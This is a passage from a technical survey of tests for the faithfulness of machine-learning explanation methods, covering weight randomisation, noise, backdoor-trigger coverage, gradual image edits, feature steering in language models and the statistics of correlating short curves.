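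Binder and colleagues still accept that a change in the model should change the explanation. They recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether the weights have any effect, and not to rank methods that pass. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) likewise treats passing the test as a necessary condition. Some researchers infer more from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) follows the original procedure, with absolute rank correlations, and takes low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. That conclusion doesn't follow, since explanations consisting of random noise would also give low similarity.

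### Averaging out noise and measuring complexity

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) revised the original test, which they call the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT), in two ways.

Smooth MPRT deals with noisy explanations. The tester makes $N$ copies of the input with small random noise $\eta_i$, explains each copy, and averages the results. The score is the similarity between the average for the original model $f$ and the average for the partly random model $\hat f_l$:

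$$q=\rho\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}E(f,x+\eta_i),\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}E(\hat f_l,x+\eta_i)\right).$$

The test randomizes the layers from the input upward, so trained lower layers no longer feed random ones. Hedström and colleagues recommend 50 copies because the results changed little with more.

With 50 copies, the similarity scores of Saliency and SmoothGrad rose strongly, which means they did worse, while those of Guided Backpropagation barely changed. This fits the claim that noise had helped the gradient methods. But the largest gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet18, so noise accounts for only part of the difference.

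Averaging also changes the method being tested. Saliency averaged over noisy copies of the input is SmoothGrad, so the score no longer applies to the heat map that a user of Saliency would see. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that removing noise before the test may make the results unrepresentative.

Efficient MPRT does not compare explanations pixel by pixel. It assumes that a fully random model should have a more complex, less informative explanation than the trained one. The tester sorts the scores of an explanation $e$ into $B$ bins and computes the entropy

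$$\xi(e)=-\sum_{i=1}^{B}p_i\ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of scores in bin $i$. The test score is the relative increase after all the layers become random:

$$q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

For example, suppose an explanation gives eight pixels one score each, with six scores in one bin and two in another. Its entropy is 0.56. If the scores for the random model are spread evenly over four bins, the entropy is 1.39 and $q$ is 1.47. An explanation made of random noise has about the same entropy for both models, so its $q$ is near zero.

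In the experiments, random explanations consistently ranked lower under Efficient MPRT than under the original test, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked slightly below them. Guided Backpropagation moved above Saliency and SmoothGrad, and no method was best across all the models and datasets.

A weakness of this version is that it assumes explanations become more complex when the model is randomized. If a trained model uses many pixels to different degrees, its explanation may already have high entropy, which leaves little room for an increase. The histogram also doesn't record where the scores are, so the test can't detect an explanation that moves from the right pixels to the wrong ones without changing its distribution of scores.

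Hedström and colleagues then checked the reliability of the tests themselves. A reliable test's scores and rankings should stay the same under slight noise in the inputs or weights, and change under a severe disturbance. They combined these criteria into a reliability score from 0 to 1. The table gives the average reliability scores over their four groups of explanation methods.

| Model and data | Efficient MPRT | Smooth MPRT | Original MPRT |
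|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, Fashion-MNIST | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The original test came first in none of the 16 individual comparisons, but most of the improvements were small. Efficient MPRT's advantage is clearest on handwritten digits and disappears on the larger networks.

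All the methods they tested, including Guided Backpropagation, changed to some degree when the weights were randomized, so all of them pass by the standard that Binder and colleagues recommend. This yes-or-no version of the test is easier to defend than a ranking, but it may not rule out any method a tester is likely to consider.

### Adding noise to all the weights

Resetting a whole layer is a large step. Rahman, Lewis and Plis (2022), in *Geometrically Guided Integrated Gradients*, instead add a small amount of noise to every weight and increase it gradually:

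$$w' = w+\mathcal N(0,\epsilon I),\qquad 0\le\epsilon\le\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the model's weights. At each noise level, they record the probability of the original class and the similarity between the new explanation and the original. With enough noise, the probability should fall to $1/C$ for a model with $C$ classes, and the similarity to about zero.

This procedure records the output as well as the explanation, so it provides the model curve missing from the original test. Rahman and colleagues checked that both curves fell as the noise increased, but they did not score how closely the curves agreed.

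Rahman and colleagues tested three gradient-based methods, and all three passed. Two were Saliency and Integrated Gradients. The third was their own method, which starts from points on the Integrated Gradients path, follows the gradient upward from each, and keeps the largest gradient it finds for every pixel. They left out the usual final multiplication in Integrated Gradients because it lets the input dominate the result, but this also removed the most likely reason for a failure.

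The experiment therefore does not show that the check can separate good methods from bad. It needed at least one method that ought to fail, such as an edge detector. It should also have included random noise as a control, since random noise would meet the zero-similarity requirement at high noise levels. The problem could be seen only at the noise levels in between, as these invented figures show.

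| Series | No noise | 0.1σ | 0.2σ | 0.3σ | 0.4σ | 0.5σ | Correlation with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of original class | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 | |
| Explanation that follows the model | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Very noisy explanation | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Explanation resembling an edge detector | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

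The noisy explanation loses most of its similarity before the prediction changes. The edge-like explanation hardly changes but still has a correlation of 0.90, so the tester has to report the final similarity alongside the correlation.

An early fall in similarity is also inconclusive, because the altered model, like a later checkpoint, may use different features to produce the same probability. If similarity falls early for every method, the cause is more likely to be a change in the model than a fault in any one method.

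Using a single $\sigma$ for the whole network can perturb some layers much more than others. A common rule for setting initial weights uses a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to a unit. For a 3 by 3 window, this gives 0.27 in a first layer with three color channels and 0.021 in a layer with 512 channels. If training roughly preserves this ratio, noise that overwhelms the later layer's weights will barely alter the first layer's. Scaling the noise to the standard deviation of each layer's weights avoids this imbalance.

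A network damaged by noise can be confidently wrong. One noisy copy might give the original class a probability of 0.001 and another 0.90, even if the average over many copies is near $1/C$. The tester should therefore draw several copies at each noise level and report the spread.

### Comparing the size of the changes

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*, propose a more general criterion, Generalised Explanation Faithfulness (GEF). GEF assesses how well an explanation aligns with its model. It combines existing perturbation-based tests so that each task no longer needs its own test. It also needs no threshold, unlike trigger coverage, which depends on a cut-off such as the top 10%.

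They criticize existing tests for ignoring the geometry of the model and of the explanations. Both are nonlinear, so two changes of the same numerical size may not be equally important. For example, raising a probability from 0.50 to 0.51 makes little difference, but raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the model's estimated chance of being wrong. GEF uses differential geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces, to account for such differences.

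The benchmarks cover text, images and tables. Besides lists of importance scores, the explanations include language models' written descriptions of another model's predictions, and features from sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features of which only a few are active at once. Trigger coverage can't be computed directly for a written explanation, so a common measure would be useful, but it would also need to check the explanation's content. If a score depended only on how much two explanations differ, a language model could score well by changing its wording whenever the model it was explaining changed, even if every version was false.

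### Checking which inputs and neurons matter to both

The tests so far compare how much the prediction and the explanation change. Tan's *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (2025) instead compares which parts of the input or model cause those changes. If switching off a group of neurons greatly alters a prediction, it should also greatly alter the explanation.

In the version that changes the model, Tan groups a convolutional layer's weights by output channel and switches off some groups with random masks. After each mask, the tester records the new probability and the Spearman correlation between the new explanation and the original. Each channel left on receives two credits, one equal to 1 minus the absolute change in probability and the other equal to the correlation. The credits add up over thousands of masks.

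Suppose a layer has three channels, and the original probability is 0.90.

| Channels left on | New probability | Credit for prediction | Credit for explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The prediction totals for channels 1, 2 and 3 are 0.95, 0.30 and 1.25, and the explanation totals are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.90. Channel 3 has the highest total and channel 2 the lowest in both sets, so their rank correlation, the final score, is 1. In the version that changes the input, Tan masks patches of about 50 pixels instead of channels.

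Tan compared six explanation methods with random explanations, which should score about zero. When the masks covered parts of the input, every method except Grad-CAM averaged above 0.6 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, DeepLIFT scored highest at 0.351, while LRP fell from 0.609 on MNIST to -0.012. Scores were lower when the masks covered groups of neurons. Integrated Gradients scored highest on MNIST at 0.32 but dropped by 0.25 on CIFAR-10, where DeepLIFT stayed above 0.1. Agreement was much better in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones, and Tan recommends testing the top convolutional layers.

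The low scores could come from poor explanations or from the masks. Tan acknowledges that both kinds of mask can produce out-of-distribution behavior. Switching off some units in a fully connected layer may badly impair the rest, because the units depend heavily on each other.

Tan also asked 21 people to rate explanations of a vision transformer's predictions on ImageNet. Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM did well both with the participants and on the input version of the test. This agreement concerns how plausible the explanations look to people, and adds little evidence that they are faithful to the model. The ranking also differed considerably from the one on CIFAR-10, where Grad-CAM had scored 0.052 and DeepLIFT had come first, so results for one model may not hold for another.

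### Random damage compared with learning

Most of the weight tests are cheap. The following counts are for one input and a ResNet18, treated as having 18 layers.

| Test | Explanations per input | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer randomization | 19 | None |
| Smooth MPRT, 50 noisy copies | 950 | None |
| Efficient MPRT | 2 | None |
| Gradual noise, 10 levels with 20 draws each | 201 | None |
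| Sensitivity Consistency, 10,000 masks per layer | About 10,000 per layer tested | None |
| EMBT, 11 checkpoints | 11 | Training in the backdoor |

Tan left out LIME and similar methods because of the computation they require. With 500 samples per explanation, LIME would take five million forward passes for one image and one layer.

Randomly damaged models are less realistic than training checkpoints. Binder and colleagues point out that a network with random top layers is implausible given the training data and unlike anything an engineer would deploy. A checkpoint is a stage in training a working model, though the earliest checkpoints may be almost as erratic as a randomized network. Adding a small amount of noise to the weights is a reasonable compromise, since the model still works and its output changes gradually.

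Adebayo and colleagues also tested explanations by changing what the model learns. They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a second model until it predicted the shuffled labels for more than 95% of those images. It could do this only by memorizing them, and on new images it did no better than guessing. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, and Integrated Gradients still showed the digit's shape clearly. This test avoids random weights, but it requires a full training run and produces only two models to compare instead of a gradual series.

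Passing any of the weight tests shows less than passing EMBT, because the weight tests have no independent record of where the important features are. Layer-by-layer randomization, Efficient MPRT, gradual noise and Sensitivity Consistency would all give a method the same scores if it turned every heat map upside down, as would EMT.

Weight tests also provide more evidence about a method than about any single explanation. Shanklin and colleagues limit their general framework for measuring faithfulness to tests of a fixed model. Someone who has to explain a particular loan decision needs to know whether the explanation fits the model that made the decision. Evidence that the method would have given a different explanation for a damaged model is relevant but does not settle that question.

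Combining the two approaches would provide a known location without a series of checkpoints. The tester adds increasing noise to the weights of a finished model with a backdoor, and records the target label's probability and the trigger coverage for the same triggered image. As the noise destroys the model's response to the trigger, a faithful explanation should mark less of the trigger. The tester should stop adding noise when accuracy on clean images falls sharply, because after that the target label's probability may depend more on general damage than on the backdoor.

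## Changing a meaningful property by degrees

The tester knows where a planted trigger is, but an explanation method that finds a trigger such as a white square may still miss the fur, hair or skin that an ordinary model uses. To get a model curve without a trigger, the tester can change, in small steps, a recognizable property of one image and record the model's prediction at each step.

Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, gradually change a property of an image and measure how a classifier's output changes. They use the results to explain individual predictions (for instance, that fur color drives a model's prediction for a particular dog), not to test other explanations. Their curves can still serve as a reference for importance scores, because the changes to the image don't depend on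 any explanation method.

### Measuring the whole curve

Let $I_x$ be the image in which property $X$ has the value $x$, and let $F(I_x)$ be the model's output for one class. For a set $\mathfrak{X}$ of equally spaced values, the expected property gradient magnitude is the average absolute slope of the output:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[|\nabla_X F|\big]\approx\frac{1}{|\mathfrak{X}|}\sum_{x\in\mathfrak{X}}\big|\nabla_x F(I_x)\big| .$$

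The slopes come from differences between the outputs for neighboring images. A score of 0.01 means the output changes by one percentage point per step on average.

With only two images, the score is $|F(I_1)-F(I_0)|$, an ordinary before-and-after comparison. Intermediate steps matter when the effect reverses. Penzel and Denzler give the example of a young person whose hair turns from brown to gray to white. An age classifier may shift toward "old" when the hair is gray and back toward "young" when it is white, since some young people dye their hair platinum. If the probability of "young" is 0.90, 0.70, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90 across five images, the before-and-after difference is zero, even though the output changes by an average of 0.25 between neighboring images.

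The total movement can never be smaller than the difference between the two ends:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}|F_i-F_{i-1}|\ \ge\ |F_n-F_0| .$$

The two are equal only if the curve never reverses direction. Random fluctuations also add to the total, so a model can get a high score without responding systematically to the property. Penzel and Denzler therefore add a permutation test. The score also depends on the number of steps, since dividing the same change into twice as many steps roughly halves the score.

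### Where the altered images come from

An image-editing model can change a property from a written instruction, such as "change the fur color to black". The editors that Penzel and Denzler use start from noise and remove it in stages. At each stage, the editor estimates the noise $e$ in the current picture $z$ twice, once with the instruction $c$ and once without it, and combines the estimates:

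$$\bar e = e(z,\varnothing)+s\,\big(e(z,c)-e(z,\varnothing)\big).$$

Raising the guidance strength $s$ makes the picture follow the instruction more closely. For the fur of one dog, raising $s$ from 1.05 to 14.7 in steps of 0.15 gave 92 images.

The image editor does not always make the change the tester asked for. When told to change the background and leave the fur alone, it sometimes changed mostly the animal, and once replaced the animal entirely. According to *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025), newer editors keep changes more local, but the tester still has to check the edited images.

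Penzel and Denzler switched to ordinary image processing to change the backgrounds in ten dog and ten cat pictures, darkening or brightening pixels more the closer they were to the edge of the picture. The strongest changes still led a model with no color bias to classify some dogs as cats. Penzel and Denzler suspect that the processing had also altered the animals.

Blending gives the tester more control. To add a colored patch to a photograph, the tester mixes the patch's pixels with the original ones, gradually increasing the patch's share. The tester knows exactly which pixels changed and by how much. But a half-transparent patch may look unlike anything in the training data.

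Taking new photographs avoids editing errors, but it works only for properties that the tester can change physically. Penzel and Denzler put a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable and photographed each through a full turn. They tested CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. CLIP's scores for the stegosaurus and its descriptions were highest from the side and lowest from the front or back. Because a full turn ends where it began, comparing only the first and last photographs would have shown almost no effect of orientation.

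### Fur color and skin patches

To check the score on a known bias, Penzel and Denzler trained three copies of a network to tell cats from dogs. One was trained on ordinary photographs, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only light cats and dark dogs. The two biased models correctly classified more than 92% of photographs with their own bias, but less than 50% of photographs with the opposite bias. The table gives the scores for one picture of a dog.

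| Training photographs | Fur color | Background | Prediction flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix | 0.0099 | 0.00060 | No |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | 0.00006 | When fur changed |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | 0.00013 | When fur changed |

Fur color mattered far more than the background in every model. But the unbiased model's fur score was only about 10% below those of the biased models, even though its prediction never flipped. Over 91 steps, its score of 0.0099 adds up to a total movement of about 0.90. Its probability of "cat" stayed below 0.50, so a steady rise could account for at most 0.50 of that movement, and the rest must have come from the curve going up and down. The score should therefore always come with a plot of the curve and the difference between its start and end values.

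The gap was wider when Penzel and Denzler averaged the curves for ten pictures of dark cats whose fur they lightened. The unbiased model scored 0.0064, and the biased models scored 0.0121 and 0.0108. Averaging cancels fluctuations that differ from picture to picture, which may explain part of the wider gap.

Penzel and Denzler's skin experiment used a bias found in real medical images. In a public archive of skin photographs, some pictures of harmless moles show large colored patches next to the mole. A model trained on these pictures can learn that a patch means "harmless". The researchers trained four networks with and without such pictures, then blended patches into ten photographs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

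| Network | Trained without patches | Trained with patches |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.00061 | 0.00531 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.00018 | 0.00495 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.00001 | 0.00519 |
| Vision transformer | 0.00016 | 0.00208 |

When the training data contained patches, the three convolutional networks' predictions changed on average from melanoma to harmless as the patch appeared. The vision transformer's output shifted in the same direction, but on average not enough to change its prediction. Such a patch works much like a backdoor trigger. Its location is known, so the tester can compute trigger coverage for it without designing an artificial trigger.

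### Reliance that rises and falls during training

Penzel and Denzler also tracked the score during training. They trained eight types of network to label faces as young or old, each once from random weights and once from weights pretrained on ImageNet. After each of 100 epochs, they turned the hair of one young face gray in steps and measured each network's response.

All eight networks relied more on hair color, on average, when they started from ImageNet weights than from random ones. DenseNet121 had the largest gap, averaging 0.0319 with ImageNet weights and 0.0033 with random weights. The prediction flipped at 86 of the 101 checkpoints with ImageNet weights and at 5 with random weights.

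The networks' use of hair color fluctuated during training. In the pretrained DenseNet121 especially, the score rose and fell sharply between epochs, even late ones. That network classified the unedited face correctly after every epoch, so its accuracy on that face did not reflect these swings.

EMT could penalize a faithful explanation for following these swings, as it could with the airplane model that switched from sky to wings. But the swings also allow a stricter test, because the model's reliance on a known property both rises and falls.

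For that test, the tester records the hair-color score at each checkpoint and compares it with how much the importance of the hair changes between the unedited face and the grayest one. The importance of the unedited hair alone isn't enough, because many of the networks hardly responded until the hair reached a certain shade, and then their output dropped quickly.

The effect of hair color also depends on the face. On a second young face, hair color had almost no effect, and nearly all the networks classified the face correctly throughout the edit. Penzel and Denzler suggest that other signs of age, such as visible makeup, outweighed hair color. A curve measured on one face therefore can't serve as a reference for explanations of another.

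### Comparing the curve with importance scores

To use a property curve as a test, the tester needs a region $R$ of the image that contains the property, such as the dog's fur. At each step, the tester explains the same class and adds up the signed scores in the region:

$$e_i=\sum_{j\in R}\phi_j(I_i),$$

where $\phi_j$ is the score of pixel $j$. A simple case shows why this sum should follow the model. Suppose the model's raw score for "cat" is $a(x_R)+b(x_{\text{rest}})$, one part from the fur and one from everything else. With baseline $x'$, the Integrated Gradients scores in the fur add up to $a(x_R)-a(x'_R)$. If only the fur changes, then

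$$e_i-e_0=F_i-F_0 ,$$

so the explanation curve and the model curve rise and fall together. In a real network, the fur and the rest of the image interact, and the match is only approximate.

Signed sums matter here because the fur's color may move toward the baseline. Suppose the baseline is black, and light fur lowers the raw score for "cat" by 2 compared with black fur. As the fur darkens to black, the sum rises from -2 to 0 and the model's raw score also rises by 2, so the two changes match exactly. A measure based on absolute scores, such as the share of importance inside the fur, would fall to zero, as if the fur had stopped mattering.

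Saliency needs a different comparison because a gradient describes the slope of the output rather than its level. Multiplying each pixel's signed gradient by that pixel's next change and adding the results predicts the next change in output. By calculus, this prediction is accurate for very small steps, so the useful measurement is how quickly its accuracy falls as the steps grow.

Penzel and Denzler compared heat maps by eye instead of scoring explanation methods in this way. They applied six methods (LIME, Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Occlusion and Guided Grad-CAM) to the original dog and to the same dog with black fur. Many of the maps highlighted the dog's head. With LIME and Kernel SHAP, the sign of the head's attribution matched each model's color bias and reversed for the black-furred dog, as it should if the model relies on fur color.

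They object that a single heat map does not show whether the head matters because of its shape, its ears or its color. They also found it hard to tell LIME's map for the unbiased model from its maps for the biased ones. This is weak evidence against LIME because the unbiased model's output also responded to the fur in this picture.

The comparison depends on three assumptions, and the tester can check each of them.

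- **The edit changes only the intended property.** The tester can measure how much the pixels outside $R$ change, and paste the original pixels back there if the join isn't visible. A change of shape inside $R$ is harder to measure, so someone has to inspect the images.
- **The steps are comparable in size.** With the same instruction and settings, Penzel and Denzler's editor began to change the fur at different guidance strengths in different pictures. A late start moves the changes along the curve but leaves the total movement the same. A comparison between fur and background is less secure, because one edit may simply be stronger than the other. Measuring the property itself, such as the average brightness of the fur, lets the tester choose evenly spaced images and match the ranges.
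- **The property corresponds to features that the explanation scores.** Fur color has a region, and so does a blended patch. Orientation does not, because turning a toy changes the whole outline and moves every part of it. The curve still describes the model, but there is no set of pixels whose importance should follow it.

### Steering and removing features inside a language model

A tester who changes the same units that the explanation scores does not need to find a matching region. In language models, testers can do this with the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the network's internal activity. They can remove a feature by setting its activation to zero, or steer the model by increasing the activation.

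Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared SHAP scores with the effects of both. They used GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on sentences from film reviews.

1. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict whether a sentence is positive from the features active in the network's seventh layer.
2. They used SHAP to score how much each feature contributed to the probe's prediction.
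3. They removed or steered one feature at a time and measured how far the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed.
4. They computed two rank correlations, one between the sizes of the scores and the sizes of the effects, and one that kept the signs of both.

Across the main set of 116 steered features, SHAP's correlation for size was 0.256 with a linear probe and 0.279 with a small neural network probe. The correlations for direction were -0.054 and -0.157, neither distinguishable from zero. SHAP gave some idea of which features mattered, but not of which way they would push the model.

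How the SHAP scores were averaged may explain the linear probe's poor result on direction. A feature's average SHAP score is its weight in the probe multiplied by the difference between its mean activation in the tested sentences and in 100 background sentences. Both groups come from the same collection, so the difference is mostly sampling error and its sign is nearly random. The weights alone reached 0.410 for direction.

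They compared removal and steering side by side only for a random 20 features:

| Probe | SHAP compared with | Steering | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Size of effect | -0.083 | -0.045 |
| Linear | Direction of effect | +0.119 | -0.164 |
| Neural network | Size of effect | -0.298 | +0.194 |
| Neural network | Direction of effect | +0.003 | -0.140 |

The signs differ in three of the four rows, but none of the eight correlations is distinguishable from zero. Xie and Al-Moubayed did not correlate the removal effects with the steering effects, so their study can't show whether the two interventions agree.

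SHAP did better when words were added than when they were removed. When a short clause such as "it was wonderful" was added to a neutral sentence, SHAP scored 0.792 at identifying the features whose activation had changed, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the only emotional word was deleted from a sentence, it scored 0.520.

Another problem is that SHAP explained the probe, while the interventions changed the language model, so even a perfectly accurate explanation of the probe could fail this test. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, avoid this mismatch by taking gradients through the language model itself. When a removal had an effect, these gradients predicted its direction in 91% to 97% of cases across four models. Linear probes predicted it correctly in 17% to 35% of cases, partly because a prediction of no effect counted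 as wrong.

### When removal and steering disagree

For a more direct comparison, Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, take pairs of prompts that differ in whether the model shows some behavior, such as declining to answer a question about an unfamiliar film. They install a feature by copying its value from the prompt that produces the behavior into the one that does not, and remove it by copying the value in the other direction. They report each effect as a fraction of the natural difference between the prompts, so 1 means that the feature accounts for the whole difference.

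| What they changed | Installing | Removing |
|---|---|---|
| 147 features for matching verbs to subjects, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Direction for known or unknown names, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Direction for known or unknown names, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The interventions agree for the grammar features and disagree in opposite ways for the other two. One disagreement could arise when either of two features is enough to produce a behavior, like "loved" and "superb" in the film review. Installing one feature then produces the behavior, but removing one changes nothing. The other could arise when the behavior needs both features, so that installing one does nothing and removing one stops it. Llama's results look more like the first case and Gemma's like the second, although Che and Li do not establish the cause.

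When removing a feature and steering it give conflicting results, an importance score can't match both, so the tester has to decide what the score should measure. *Many Are My Names* (2026) favors steering because removal understates the role of a feature that has backups. But steering can overstate a feature's role by pushing the model into a state it never reaches on its own.

Che and Li tested a feature in Gemma that responds to unfamiliar names. Raising it to a value near the top of its normal range made the model decline to answer 1.5 percentage points more often, which is within the margin of error. Raising it beyond any value they had observed without intervention made the model decline 12.0 points more often, but only the smaller change tests what the feature does in ordinary use.

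Explanations based on gradients also become less accurate as the change gets larger. Guo and colleagues found that their gradients predicted the effect of small steering steps almost exactly. When they steered by as much as a feature's highest observed activation, the gradients still gave the right direction for nearly all features. At five times that amount, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size in most cases.

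Strong steering can reverse the trend. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the target trait peaked at low to moderate steering strength and then weakened, while the text became less and less coherent. Comparing only no steering with strong steering could miss this peak. The force of a given setting can also vary by layer. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that one set of steering strengths applied about 2.5 times as much force at layer 24 of a model as at layer 22.

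A tester can cover both removal and steering by setting a feature's activation to a series of values. The series starts at zero, which removes the feature, and rises in equal steps through the feature's natural value in that prompt to the highest value seen on ordinary text. The importance score should predict the change in output between zero and the natural value. Steps above the natural value show whether the effect continues, levels off or reverses. Any steps beyond the normal range belong in a separate part of the results.

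## Turning two curves into a score

A trend test produces two short lists of numbers, the model curve and the explanation curve. He et al. use the Pearson correlation between them as the score. With only five or ten steps, that score is very uncertain, and two unrelated curves can score high just because both rise.

### A worked example

With $m_i$ for the model curve, $e_i$ for the explanation curve, and $\bar m$ and $\bar e$ for their means, the correlation is

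$$r=\frac{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)(e_i-\bar e)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2\ \sum_i (e_i-\bar e)^2}} .$$

Suppose the probability of the target label at five steps is 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, and three explanations have the following trigger coverage.

| Explanation | Coverage at the five steps | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.995 |
| B | 0.4, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.593 |
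| C | 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.09 | 0.995 |

For A, the means are 0.54 and 0.50. The products in the numerator add up to 0.610, and the two sums of squares are 0.752 and 0.500, so $r = 0.610/\sqrt{0.752\times 0.500} = 0.995$.

C is one tenth of A at every step, but it gets the same correlation because correlation doesn't depend on a curve's scale. C never covers more than 9% of the trigger, which is less than random marking would cover on average with the usual 10% cut-off. B always covers at least 30% but scores much lower. Reporting the correlation without the coverage can therefore make a nearly useless explanation look excellent.

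He and colleagues call correlations above 0.3 small, above 0.5 moderate, above 0.7 large and above 0.9 very large. These labels don't account for the level of the curves or the number of steps.

### Uncertainty with few steps

The usual 95% interval for a correlation $r$ from $n$ points is

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r)\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right).$$

For a correlation of 0.8, this gives an interval of about -0.28 to 0.99 with five points and 0.34 to 0.95 with ten. With four points, as in EMT with five models, the interval runs from -0.70 to almost 1. A difference between 0.8 for one method and 0.6 for another therefore means very little on such short series.

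The real uncertainty is probably larger. The formula assumes independent points, but each checkpoint starts from the weights of the one before it, and each input in PTT contains all the trigger pixels from the previous one. Ten checkpoints that barely differ from their neighbors therefore provide less information than ten independent measurements.

### Why unrelated curves correlate

An explanation D whose coverage rises by 0.2 at every step, from 0.2 to 1.0, whatever the model does, would have a correlation of 0.985 with the model curve above. If two five-point curves both rise overall and never fall, their correlation is at least 0.25, even if one jumps at the second step and the other at the last.

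Yule showed in 1926 that independent time series can have large correlations, which he called "nonsense correlation" (recounted in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, 2026). The standard example is a pair of random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. The correlation between two independent random walks is often far from zero, so it can't show whether they are related (*Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation*, 2023).

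Longer series don't prevent spurious correlations. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* proves that even distance correlation, a measure designed to detect any kind of relationship, does not shrink toward zero as the walks get longer. *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (2026) studies the same problem for rank correlations. Saving 500 checkpoints instead of 10 would make the curves more detailed but would not remove a trend they share.

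Comparing the changes from one step to the next is more useful. The model's changes in the example are 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Their correlation with the changes in coverage is 0.89 for A and 0.26 for B. D no longer gets a high score, because its changes are all the same and the correlation is undefined. C also gets 0.89, because comparing changes is no better than comparing levels at detecting low coverage.

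This approach leaves one fewer point and amplifies noise. If each coverage value has a random error of 0.05, the difference between two values has an error of about 0.07. The approach also does not solve the problem for EMT, whose two curves already consist of changes that tend to shrink together.

Using many inputs reduces the noise from individual images, but it can't remove a trend that affects them all. In EMBT, a thousand test images all pass through the same checkpoints from a single training run. Repeating the training with different random seeds and comparing the scores shows how much the result depends on a particular run.

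With several runs, the tester can also deliberately match the model curve from one run with the explanation curve from another. If the explanation follows the particular rises and falls of its own model, the correct pairs should score higher than the mismatched ones. If they score the same, the correlation may come only from both curves changing as training proceeds. PTT allows the same comparison between images if their probabilities jump at different steps.

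### Control explanations

A tester can also run the whole procedure on explanations known to be bad. Three kinds of bad explanation cover most of the ways a trend test can go wrong.

- **Random.** The tester draws new scores at random for every step and repeats this many times, which gives the range of correlations that chance produces. With five independent points and roughly normal errors, about one random explanation in 20 scores above 0.81. If a tester compared ten such explanations, there would be a 40% chance that at least one passed that mark. With ten points, the mark falls to about 0.55.
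- **Fixed.** The tester uses the same map at every step. Its correlation should be undefined, so software that returns a number for it is handling flat curves wrongly or replacing missing values without notice.
- **Edge-based.** The tester applies an edge detector to the input at each step. In EMBT this behaves like a fixed map. In PTT, the edges of the growing trigger may raise its coverage, and a method that scores no higher than the edge detector has not shown that it depends on the model.

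The first of these controls needs more than one random explanation, because a single sample can misrepresent the quality of a typical explanation, as Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025) point out in *Evaluate with the Inverse*. They propose comparing an explanation with its inverse, which ranks the features in the opposite order. For data with ten features, they computed a deletion-based score for all 3,628,800 possible rankings. Subtracting the inverse's score kept 85% of pairs of rankings in their original order. Doing as well with random explanations would require averaging more than six of them.

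The inverse takes little computation, but it suits deletion tests better than trend tests. If an explanation ranks the trigger's features above the bottom 10%, its inverse never marks them, so the inverse's coverage is zero at every step and there is no correlation to subtract.

### Shuffling the steps

A permutation test estimates how often a score as extreme as the observed one would arise if the order of the steps didn't matter. Penzel and Denzler shuffle the model's outputs 10,000 times and recompute their score, the average absolute slope, each time. If fewer than 1% of the shuffled versions give a score at least as extreme, they call the effect significant.

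But the test does not measure whether an effect is large enough to matter. In the cats-and-dogs experiment, all six combinations of model and property passed. The smallest effect was from the background, on the model trained on dark cats and light dogs. Its score was 0.00006 per step, which adds up to about half a percentage point over the whole edit. Averaging the background curves for ten pictures of dark cats gave the same model a score of 0.00004, which also passed.

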